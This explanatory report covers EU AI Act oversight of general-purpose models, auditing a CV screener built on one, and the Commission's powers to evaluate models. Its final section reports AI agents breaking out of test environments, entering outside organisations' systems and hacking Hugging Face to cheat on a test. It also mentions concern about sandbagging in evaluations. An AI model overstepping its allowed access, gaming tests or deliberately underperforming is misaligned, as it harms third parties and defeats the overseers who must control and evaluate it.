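# EU oversight of general-purpose AI models and the auditing of systems built on them

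## Model providers, integrators and deployers, and what an auditor needs from each

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act covers both AI models and the AI systems that companies build from them, with separate duties for the companies that develop models, the companies that turn models into products and the organisations that use the products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament, describes a hybrid arrangement in which the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems.

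In an audit, a regulator, a hired firm or an independent researcher checks whether a model or system does what its maker claims and what the law requires. The evidence is usually spread across several companies.

### A CV screener and the companies behind it

A CV screener ranks job applications before a person reads them. For example, a software firm might build one on a large language model that another company trained and sells access to over the internet, and an employer might then subscribe to the screener. When someone applies for a job, the screener combines the CV with the job advertisement and the software firm's instructions, and sends the text to the model company's servers. The model returns a few lines of text, the screener takes a score from them, and a recruiter sees a ranked list. The model stays with the model company throughout. The software firm can only send it text and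 receive text back, and the employer may not know which model the screener uses.

*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, gives these companies their legal names. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under their own name, for money or for free. The model company is therefore the provider of a model, and the software firm is the provider of a system. The Act also calls the software firm a "downstream provider" because its system integrates a model; "integrator" is a plainer word for this. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, and the applicant has none of these roles.

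Which duties apply to something depends on whether it is a model or a system. A general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. An AI system infers outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions from its inputs. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, according to recital 97 of the Act, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to companies' questions. In the screener, those parts are the instructions, the code that extracts the score and the recruiter's screen.

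As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that under the current definitions, it is unclear where a system with many components ends, and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. For example, a model company may run a filter on its own servers that blocks some requests before they reach the model. An auditor who sends test questions to those servers examines the model and the filter together, so it is debatable whether she has tested a model or a system.

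### One company, several roles

A company's role depends on what it does with a particular model or system, so the same company can have more than one role. If the model company sells its own CV screener, it has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, which reports on the Commission's guidelines. If the employer's own programmers build a screener on a rented model for the company's recruiters, the employer is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" under Article 3 includes supply for one's own use.

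An employer can also become a provider without writing any code. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. A personnel department that subscribes to a general chatbot and starts ranking applicants with it has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use may therefore leave the department with a provider's duties and no right to the maker's help under this provision.

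An integrator rarely becomes a model provider. If the software firm fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it further on its own examples of good and bad applications, the Commission's guidelines treat the firm as a model provider only if this extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, over thirty times the amount that marks a model as general-purpose. Even then, the firm only has to document its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Almost every integrator will therefore remain answerable for a system whose model legally and physically belongs to someone else.

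### What an audit needs, and who has it

An auditor checking whether the screener treats applicants fairly can use different kinds of evidence. The table shows who would normally hold each kind when the three companies are separate and the software firm hosts the screener.

| Evidence | Model company | Software firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | Holds it | Gets a general description | Can read the public summary |
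| Technical documentation of the model | Holds all of it | Gets a shorter version | Has no direct right to it |
| Weights and internal states | Holds them | Has none, unless the weights are public | Has none, unless the weights are public |
| The screener's instructions, filters and settings | Sees at most what passes through its servers | Holds them | Sees the settings it can change |
| Behaviour under test | Can test the model in any way it likes | Can test the model from outside, and the whole screener | Can test the screener |
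| Usage logs | Has records of calls to the model | Has prompts, outputs and scores | Has whatever the product lets it export |
| Context of use | Knows little | Knows the intended purpose | Knows the jobs, the applicants and what recruiters do with the scores |

Logs are the least settled entry. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The system's provider must keep these logs when it controls them, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must likewise keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Neither rule specifies who controls the logs. With a subscription product, that depends mostly on where the software runs and what the contract provides, so an auditor would do well to ask about it first.

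The employer's knowledge is easy to undervalue. Only the employer can find out whether recruiters read past the first twenty names, or whether a low score means that nobody opens the CV. The same scores can do a great deal of harm in one personnel department and hardly any in another, depending on how recruiters use them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally that no single party sees everything, because a developer's internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users notice behaviour that may never appear in controlled tests.

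### Levels of access

Auditors classify their access by how much of the model they can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and analyse its outputs. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given input). Grey-box access gives a partial view of these internals. An auditor with black-box access can submit the same CV under two names and compare the scores. With white-box access, she can also look for signs that the model internally represents an applicant's sex or origin, even when the scores are the same.

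Much of what an auditor wants is outside the model. The same work uses "outside-the-box" access for source code, training data and the developer's internal test results, and conversations with staff also fit this category. An auditor could use this access to learn things that test CVs would not reveal. For example, a developer's test reports could show whether anyone checked the model for bias in hiring, and an engineer could explain why the team filtered out one source of text and kept another.

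Definitions of access levels vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, and reserves "grey-box" for a party that holds a product's logs, prompts and configuration but not the model's weights or data. Its typical grey-box investigator is a business that runs another company's model, which describes the software firm well. But weights and training data are worth treating separately, because some companies publish their models' weights but not the training data. A software firm that builds on such a model can examine its internals, but may receive less documentation, because the European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of openly licensed models from having to write documentation for authorities and integrators, unless the model carries systemic risk.

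*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, found that third parties often got only black-box access, and that even this was at the developer's discretion. It reported that known cases of deeper access were limited to items such as some non-public documents, model variants without the usual refusals, written assurances from companies on specific claims, and one staff interview. An auditor hired by the employer starts with even less access, because the employer cannot pass on access that it does not have.

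### When the duties begin

The Act's duties start at different times for the three companies. The current dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation the EU published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools were due to start.

| Date | What begins | Effect on the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers | The model company must document any model it launches from this date |
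| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers, including fines | The AI Office can act against the model company |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | An older model loses its exemption |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, hiring among them | The software firm and the employer come under the high-risk rules |
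| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | None |

Model providers thus had duties for a year before they could be fined. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on models applied from August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers did not. The AI Office began enforcement at the end of that year and can now demand information, examine models and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Older models have a later deadline, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. A screener that still runs on a model from early 2025 may therefore depend on a provider that has no duty to share the model's documentation until August 2027.

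The rules for high-risk systems were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists all of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, as postponed. This includes the rules on role changes, logs and employers' duties described above, as well as the technical requirements. Until December 2027, an audit of the screener has to rely on other law, a contract or voluntary cooperation.

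Some screeners will be exempt even after that. High-risk systems already on the market before the starting date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, and one copy lawfully sold before that date extends the exemption to later copies of the same type. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Neither the amended article nor its recital settles whether switching to a newer underlying model counts as a significant change. This may be the most important question for such products, because software firms replace the model far more often than they redesign the product.

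### Duties in one company, evidence in another

From December 2027 the software firm must be able to show that its screener meets the Act's requirements. The amended Article 10 requires systems that use trained models to be built on training, validation and testing data of adequate quality, and requires their providers to look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. If the language model has learned from its training text to rate applicants with a career gap lower, the firm can measure the effect and try to work around it with better instructions. But it cannot trace or remove the cause, because it has never seen the model's training data or weights.

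Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the screener, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The employer depends on instructions from the software firm to do all of this, and the software firm in turn depends on the model company.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that an integrator should answer to show compliance, but notes that they assume information integrators may lack. The documents that model providers must pass on are high-level, and trade secrecy can further reduce the detail in them. The Act leaves the provider and integrator to settle the rest in a written agreement. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the literature on audits, finding that firms further down the chain inherit performance and safety problems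 that they have poor means of examining.

For many purposes, an auditor can check a hiring tool for discrimination without the training data, by running CVs through the screener and collecting the scores. This is the main reason to think that an audit can proceed without the model company's help. But the results apply only to the CVs tested and the model version in use that day. They give little indication of why a CV scored low or whether the next version will behave the same way. To find out, the auditor needs the model company's records or access to its model, which neither the employer nor the software firm has the authority to give.

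## The Commission's power to examine a model

The European Commission has the authority to examine a general-purpose AI model, but national authorities do not. According to RGPD's *Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, Article 88 of the AI Act lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers. The procedure can start with informal talks, move on to requests for documents and tests of the model, and end in corrective measures and fines, though the Commission need not go through every stage.

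The Act describes most of these steps in a few lines. The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a more technical law that the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 to put the Act into practice. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

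### Talks and requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help site for companies, describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". The AI Office held these talks for a year before its formal powers began, and plans to use those powers where talks are not enough.

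The Act also provides for a more official "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may, but need not, open before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. Under the implementing regulation, even an invitation to such a dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine the provider for the conduct under investigation. Restarts can extend that period to at most ten years, not counting time spent in court.

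The formal procedure usually begins with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may demand the documentation that model providers must keep and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they supply.

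The Commission sets a deadline for each request, as the Act has no standard one. It can extend the deadline if the provider gives reasons before it expires.

A request under Article 91 must also concern the model provider's compliance. Suppose that a CV screener built on a model gives low scores to applicants with career gaps. Whether the screener is lawful is mainly a question about the software firm and the employer, so the Commission would have to connect the low scores to one of the model provider's own duties. It could ask, for example, whether the provider's technical documentation accurately describes the model's known limitations.

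### Grounds for testing a model

In an evaluation, the AI Office examines the model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows this for two purposes. The AI Office can check whether the provider of any general-purpose model complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without first requesting information, but only for models with systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the Board, a body of member state representatives, but it does not need the Board's consent.

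CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from an association of computer, communications and internet companies, argues that access to a model should be a last resort. That is a fair reading of the rule on compliance checks, but it fits investigations of systemic risk less well, because the Commission can demand access to a highly capable model even if the provider has not withheld any documents.

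### How an alert can start an evaluation

Outside scientists can trigger an investigation of systemic risk. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel, the most that *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

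A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. It can ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete. If it decides to act, it informs the Board and can then request information, evaluate the model or ask for corrective measures, with a rapporteur and two other panel members advising. The AI Office can also close the alert without acting, so the panel cannot require it to evaluate a model.

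The panel may alert the Commission to a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, but Article 92 limits investigations of systemic risk to models with systemic risk. If an alert concerned any other model, the Commission would presumably have to classify it as having systemic risk first, or begin with a request for information and a compliance check.

The panel also has little evidence of its own. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider. The AI Office then weighs the request against the provider's trade secrets, and only the rapporteur and the two contributors see what the provider supplies. Otherwise the panel relies on public information, hearings and what its members can learn by testing a model from outside.

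### What access includes

Article 92 itself mentions only access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a software firm's program sends text to a model and receives the reply. The 2026 implementing regulation names several deeper forms of access, but does not explain what each is for. Some likely uses are:

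| Access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send test questions and compare the answers, as an integrator can |
| Source code | See how the provider's programs filter or alter a request before the model receives it |
| Model weights | Study the model's internal values, or train a copy further to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check that the version under test is the one customers use |
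| Inspecting and modifying the system's state | Change an instruction or an internal value during a conversation and observe the effect |

The Commission's access to a model may include everything the provider's own employees have, or more. The Commission can therefore get both black-box and white-box access, which no integrator or deployer can demand. The list of what this access may include does not mention training data, but it is open-ended.

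The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum speeds. These matter because an evaluation may need a very large number of queries, and a provider that grants access could still make the evaluation impossible by answering too slowly. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A cap on the number of queries, or a filter that blocks questions an evaluator needs to ask, could fall under this ban.

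Evaluators have good reason to want more than an API. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, which tests AI models, warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately performed below its ability without METR noticing. The institute also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of a model without safeguards, so that evaluators could measure what the model can do before the provider restrains it. The final text does not mention such versions, but the Commission has a strong case for requesting one if the provider's employees can use it.

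The Commission may also require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions as they arrive and adjust the model's behaviour before the tests end.

### Who carries out the tests

The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list based on such a call, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. It will probably need them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified evaluators as even smaller. It cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models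 by 2030.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, personnel or resources shared with a provider, earlier appointments as an evaluator, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. No factor automatically disqualifies an expert. Someone who left a model company 14 months ago may well qualify, though the Commission can look back further than 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

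The Future of Life Institute found the draft version of this test weaker than the rules of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. But the institute also proposed ignoring past ties to model companies until August 2028, because so few qualified people work anywhere else. This seems a sensible compromise for a young field, provided that the public can see the ties, which the final text does not ensure. It requires outside experts to make the same declaration as members of the scientific panel, but only the panel members' declarations must be public.

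CCIA Europe objected to appointing panel members as evaluators. It argued that the panel's job is to alert the AI Office to risks, so having its members evaluate models could compromise their impartiality. A member who voted for an alert might then test the model that the alert concerned. The 2025 regulation on the panel does not prevent this. It addresses the opposite case, in which work as an evaluator interferes with a member's current panel task, and has the Commission give that task to someone else.

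### Corrective measures, withdrawal and recall

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request measures from the provider under Article 93 of the AI Act. It may ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright policy and, for companies outside the EU, the appointment of a representative. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission may ask for measures to reduce the risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

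Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the testing, risk-reduction and security duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission normally has to evaluate a model before it can request measures against a systemic risk. It can request the model's withdrawal without an evaluation, provided the measure is "necessary and appropriate". The provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this arrangement to settlements in EU competition law.

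In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can even ban a provider from making a model available if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. If the model behind a CV screener were banned, the firm selling the screener would have to switch to another model or withdraw the product, even if the screener itself had broken no rule.

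### Fines, including fines for refusing

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, or nine months of its revenue, and one with a turnover of €300 billion could be fined up to €9 billion. Christoph puts Alphabet's ceiling above €9 billion and notes that the EU's laws on online platforms and data protection allow higher percentages, 6% and 4% respectively.

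These are maximum amounts. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made under the Code of Practice. It must also keep the fine proportionate, which matters most for small companies because Article 101 sets no lower maximum for them.

The Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine: breaching the relevant rules of the Act, failing to comply with a request for information or answering it wrongly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and failing to give access for an evaluation. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for withholding a model that would have passed every test. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy if the provider openly refused.

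The maximum fine for refusal is also 3% of turnover or €15 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or deny access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. For the provider with a turnover of €300 billion, that tier would reduce the maximum fine from €9 billion to €3 billion.

The consequences are less clear if a provider pays the fine and still refuses access. Articles 91 to 93 do not allow officials to enter a company's offices and take the weights, so access depends on the provider's cooperation. Other EU laws provide for periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments once, in a sentence on how to set the amount, but does not specify when the Commission may impose them or how high they may be. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to fill this gap. The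 final regulation sets time limits for imposing and collecting the payments, but still does not specify the grounds for them or a maximum amount. The Commission's stronger option against a provider that keeps refusing may be to request that it restrict or withdraw the model, since Article 93 does not require a completed evaluation before such a request.

### The provider's defence

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

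Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. The unredacted file is open only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has hired and named in advance, and they may not share its contents with the provider. The file may contain papers from competitors or customers, so this lets the advisers check the evidence without revealing a rival's secrets to the provider's engineers. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers.

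Integrators have a small part in these proceedings. Since 31 July 2026, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has set out how they can complain about a model provider they believe has broken its duties. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the integrator before closing those proceedings without a fine. The software firm that makes the CV screener could complain that it never received adequate documentation. The employer could not use this channel, because it does not supply a system.

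Complaining may be risky for a firm whose product depends on the company it complains about. The Future of Life Institute warned that such a firm could face worse access, higher prices or termination, and asked for explicit protection of the complainant's identity. The final regulation protects confidential information in general but does not mention complainants' identities.

### What changed after the consultation

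The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026) quoted the draft at length, so readers can compare many passages with the final version. The draft's critics included CCIA Europe and BSA (2026), a business software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 | Did industry get what it asked for? |
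|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of access | No test of necessity | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Partly |
| Weights, source code and hosting | On the list | On the list | No |
| Employee-level access | On the list | On the list, and expressly not the limit | No |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it | Barely |
| Choice of experts | No formal way to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations | Largely |
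| Experts' security | Commission takes their protocols into account | Commission also assesses them, and experts must maintain them | Partly |
| Real-time data | Commission decides how to receive it | Commission may first invite the provider's proposals | Partly |
| Interim measures | Allowed before proceedings open | Allowed before proceedings open | No |
| Time to reply | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | Partly; CCIA Europe wanted four weeks or more |
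| Length of reply | 50 pages | 50 pages | No |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By decision, with examples of possible reasons | Barely |

Industry won mostly procedural safeguards, while the Commission kept the access it had proposed and widened it in one respect. CCIA Europe had complained that the list of access types seemed open-ended, and the final text says explicitly that access "may include but is not limited to" what employees have.

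The most serious objection concerned the security of model weights. Anyone who obtains the weights of a closed model can run it without the provider's safeguards, and a thief could sell them. BSA cited a 2024 RAND study that counted 38 ways of attacking model weights, and argued that regulators cannot ask companies to guard their weights and then demand access to them. It proposed controlled access through an API, with records of every use, or testing in a secure environment that the provider runs. But METR's experience with o3 shows what tests from outside can miss. The regulation also does not require weights to leave the provider's premises, so the Commission could have its experts work on the provider's machines, under conditions set in its decision. The risk therefore depends on how the Commission writes those decisions, and industry has no guarantee that it will choose the safer arrangement.

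BSA's request to remove source code was weaker, because Article 92 itself names source code and an implementing regulation cannot overrule the Act. Its point about hosting was better, because many providers supply their models through cloud companies and may have no legal right to let the Commission into those companies' data centres. Anyone can run an openly published model, so it may be on thousands of machines that its provider does not know about. BSA asked the Commission to limit this access to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. The final text does not include that limit and leaves the problem to individual decisions.

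CCIA Europe worried that an expert who evaluated several competing providers might carry trade secrets from one to another. The final text makes earlier evaluations part of the independence test but does not forbid an expert from evaluating competitors. A ban could leave the Commission with no one to appoint, because the field has so few evaluators. The main protections are therefore the confidentiality duties that the regulation places on experts and the provider's new right to raise concerns about a particular expert.

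The dispute over logging is harder to settle, because both sides want to guard against misuse. A provider that can see the tests could tamper with them, but without logs it cannot tell whether an evaluator copied more than the evaluation required or an intruder used the evaluator's account. CCIA Europe added that switching off logs could conflict with the Act's cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk. It suggested controlled test environments, and BSA suggested a logging procedure agreed by both sides. The regulation includes neither proposal, but the Commission may switch off logging only as far as necessary, so it could still accept a compromise, such as sealed records that an independent party holds until the evaluation is over.

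CCIA Europe's strongest legal argument was against interim measures. It argued that the Act gives no power to order them against models, and that an implementing regulation cannot create one. The Act does authorise the Commission to set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but a sales ban imposed before any proceedings have opened does not fit easily under either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request a model's withdrawal. CCIA Europe also wanted providers to have a hearing before any interim measure. The Act may already provide for this, because a recital that Springlex reproduces gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law, with the necessary adaptations. The first provider to receive an interim order would have good reason to raise these questions in court. It might also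 test whether the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring the order, since Article 101 refers to measures under Article 93 and does not mention interim orders.

The Future of Life Institute, a civil society group, asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, excluding trade secrets, and to let researchers and affected companies submit evidence. The final regulation does not require publication. It gives only the provider under investigation access to the file, and restricts the use of the documents to those proceedings and related court cases. If the Commission examined the model behind a CV screener, the employer's auditor would have no right under the regulation to learn the findings.

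## The first information requests, August to October 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. These agents were running inside the companies that built them, so no integrator or deployer had any record of the events. The two providers and the organisations whose systems the agents had entered held the evidence.

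### Agents that left their test environments

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Anthropic reported the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems (AFP, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

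*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had already escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act requires. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test.

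The AI Office can request records only of incidents it knows about, and the RubyGems case suggests that it cannot rely on providers to report every incident.

### The August requests to more than 30 companies

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and who therefore saw the AI Office's approach at first hand. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August, so the date of 29 August given in some reports cannot be right. That date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission spoke publicly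 about the requests again on 1 September.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the letters. The Commission did not name them.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered and risks a fine only if it replies with false or misleading information. The AI Act has no such exception for model providers.

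Accounts of the questions differ. A Commission spokesman told AFP that they mostly concerned safety and copyright. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models and covered three topics. The first was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the three topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

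These accounts are compatible if the AI Office sent a common set of questions to everyone and a longer set to some. Mätzler describes this arrangement, in which providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their testing and security duties under Article 55. Virkkunen's three topics fit that article well.

The question about external evaluation is whether a provider allows independent outsiders to test its models. The question about monitoring is how the provider tracks a model after release, and it is the most relevant to a product such as the CV screener. The answer could show whether the provider would notice from its records that a customer was ranking job applicants, but it goes to the Commission, not to the employer or the software firm.

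### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

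These may have been the August letters or new ones. The topics Virkkunen named in Dublin match the August round, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report and dates the requests about the breaches to October. Most likely, a general questionnaire went out in August, followed by more specific questions to the two companies.

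The voluntary documents seem to have lacked details that the Commission requested. It asked for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a November report of additional questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents may be the most useful of these, because a company that shares documents voluntarily can describe one incident in great detail and leave out the others.

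The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Bot Mutiny reports that the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". This reading rests mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. OpenAI and Anthropic have a stronger argument under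 Article 2(8) than under Article 2(6), because they test most of their models in order to sell them.

The Act's structure also favours Scannell. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The Commission holds that a provider's duties begin much earlier. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". At least one duty clearly starts before release. According to the Commission's help site, a provider that knows a model in development will be among the most advanced has to report this to the Commission. This makes it harder to argue that the Act has no bearing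 on development at all. But a duty to notify the Commission of a model does not by itself give the AI Office a right to the model's test records, and the Commission's reading does not bind the courts.

A narrower argument applies to models that are already on sale. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so a provider that retests a released model can hardly rely on it. Euronews reported that the models in both incidents were not yet on the EU market, but Stan describes one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when it escaped, the exemption would not cover that model. When a company tests a new version of a released model, the dispute is over whether the two versions are the same model. The Commission's guidelines favour the AI Office here, because they treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same life cycle.

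A related problem is whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which it would, along with the objections from Articles 2(6) and 2(8). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they never released it. These arguments help the AI Office most with a model that employees already use in their daily work, and less with one that has only run in tests.

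The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that accidentally breaks out of a laboratory and into Hugging Face's systems does not meet that definition, even though it is operating in real-world conditions.
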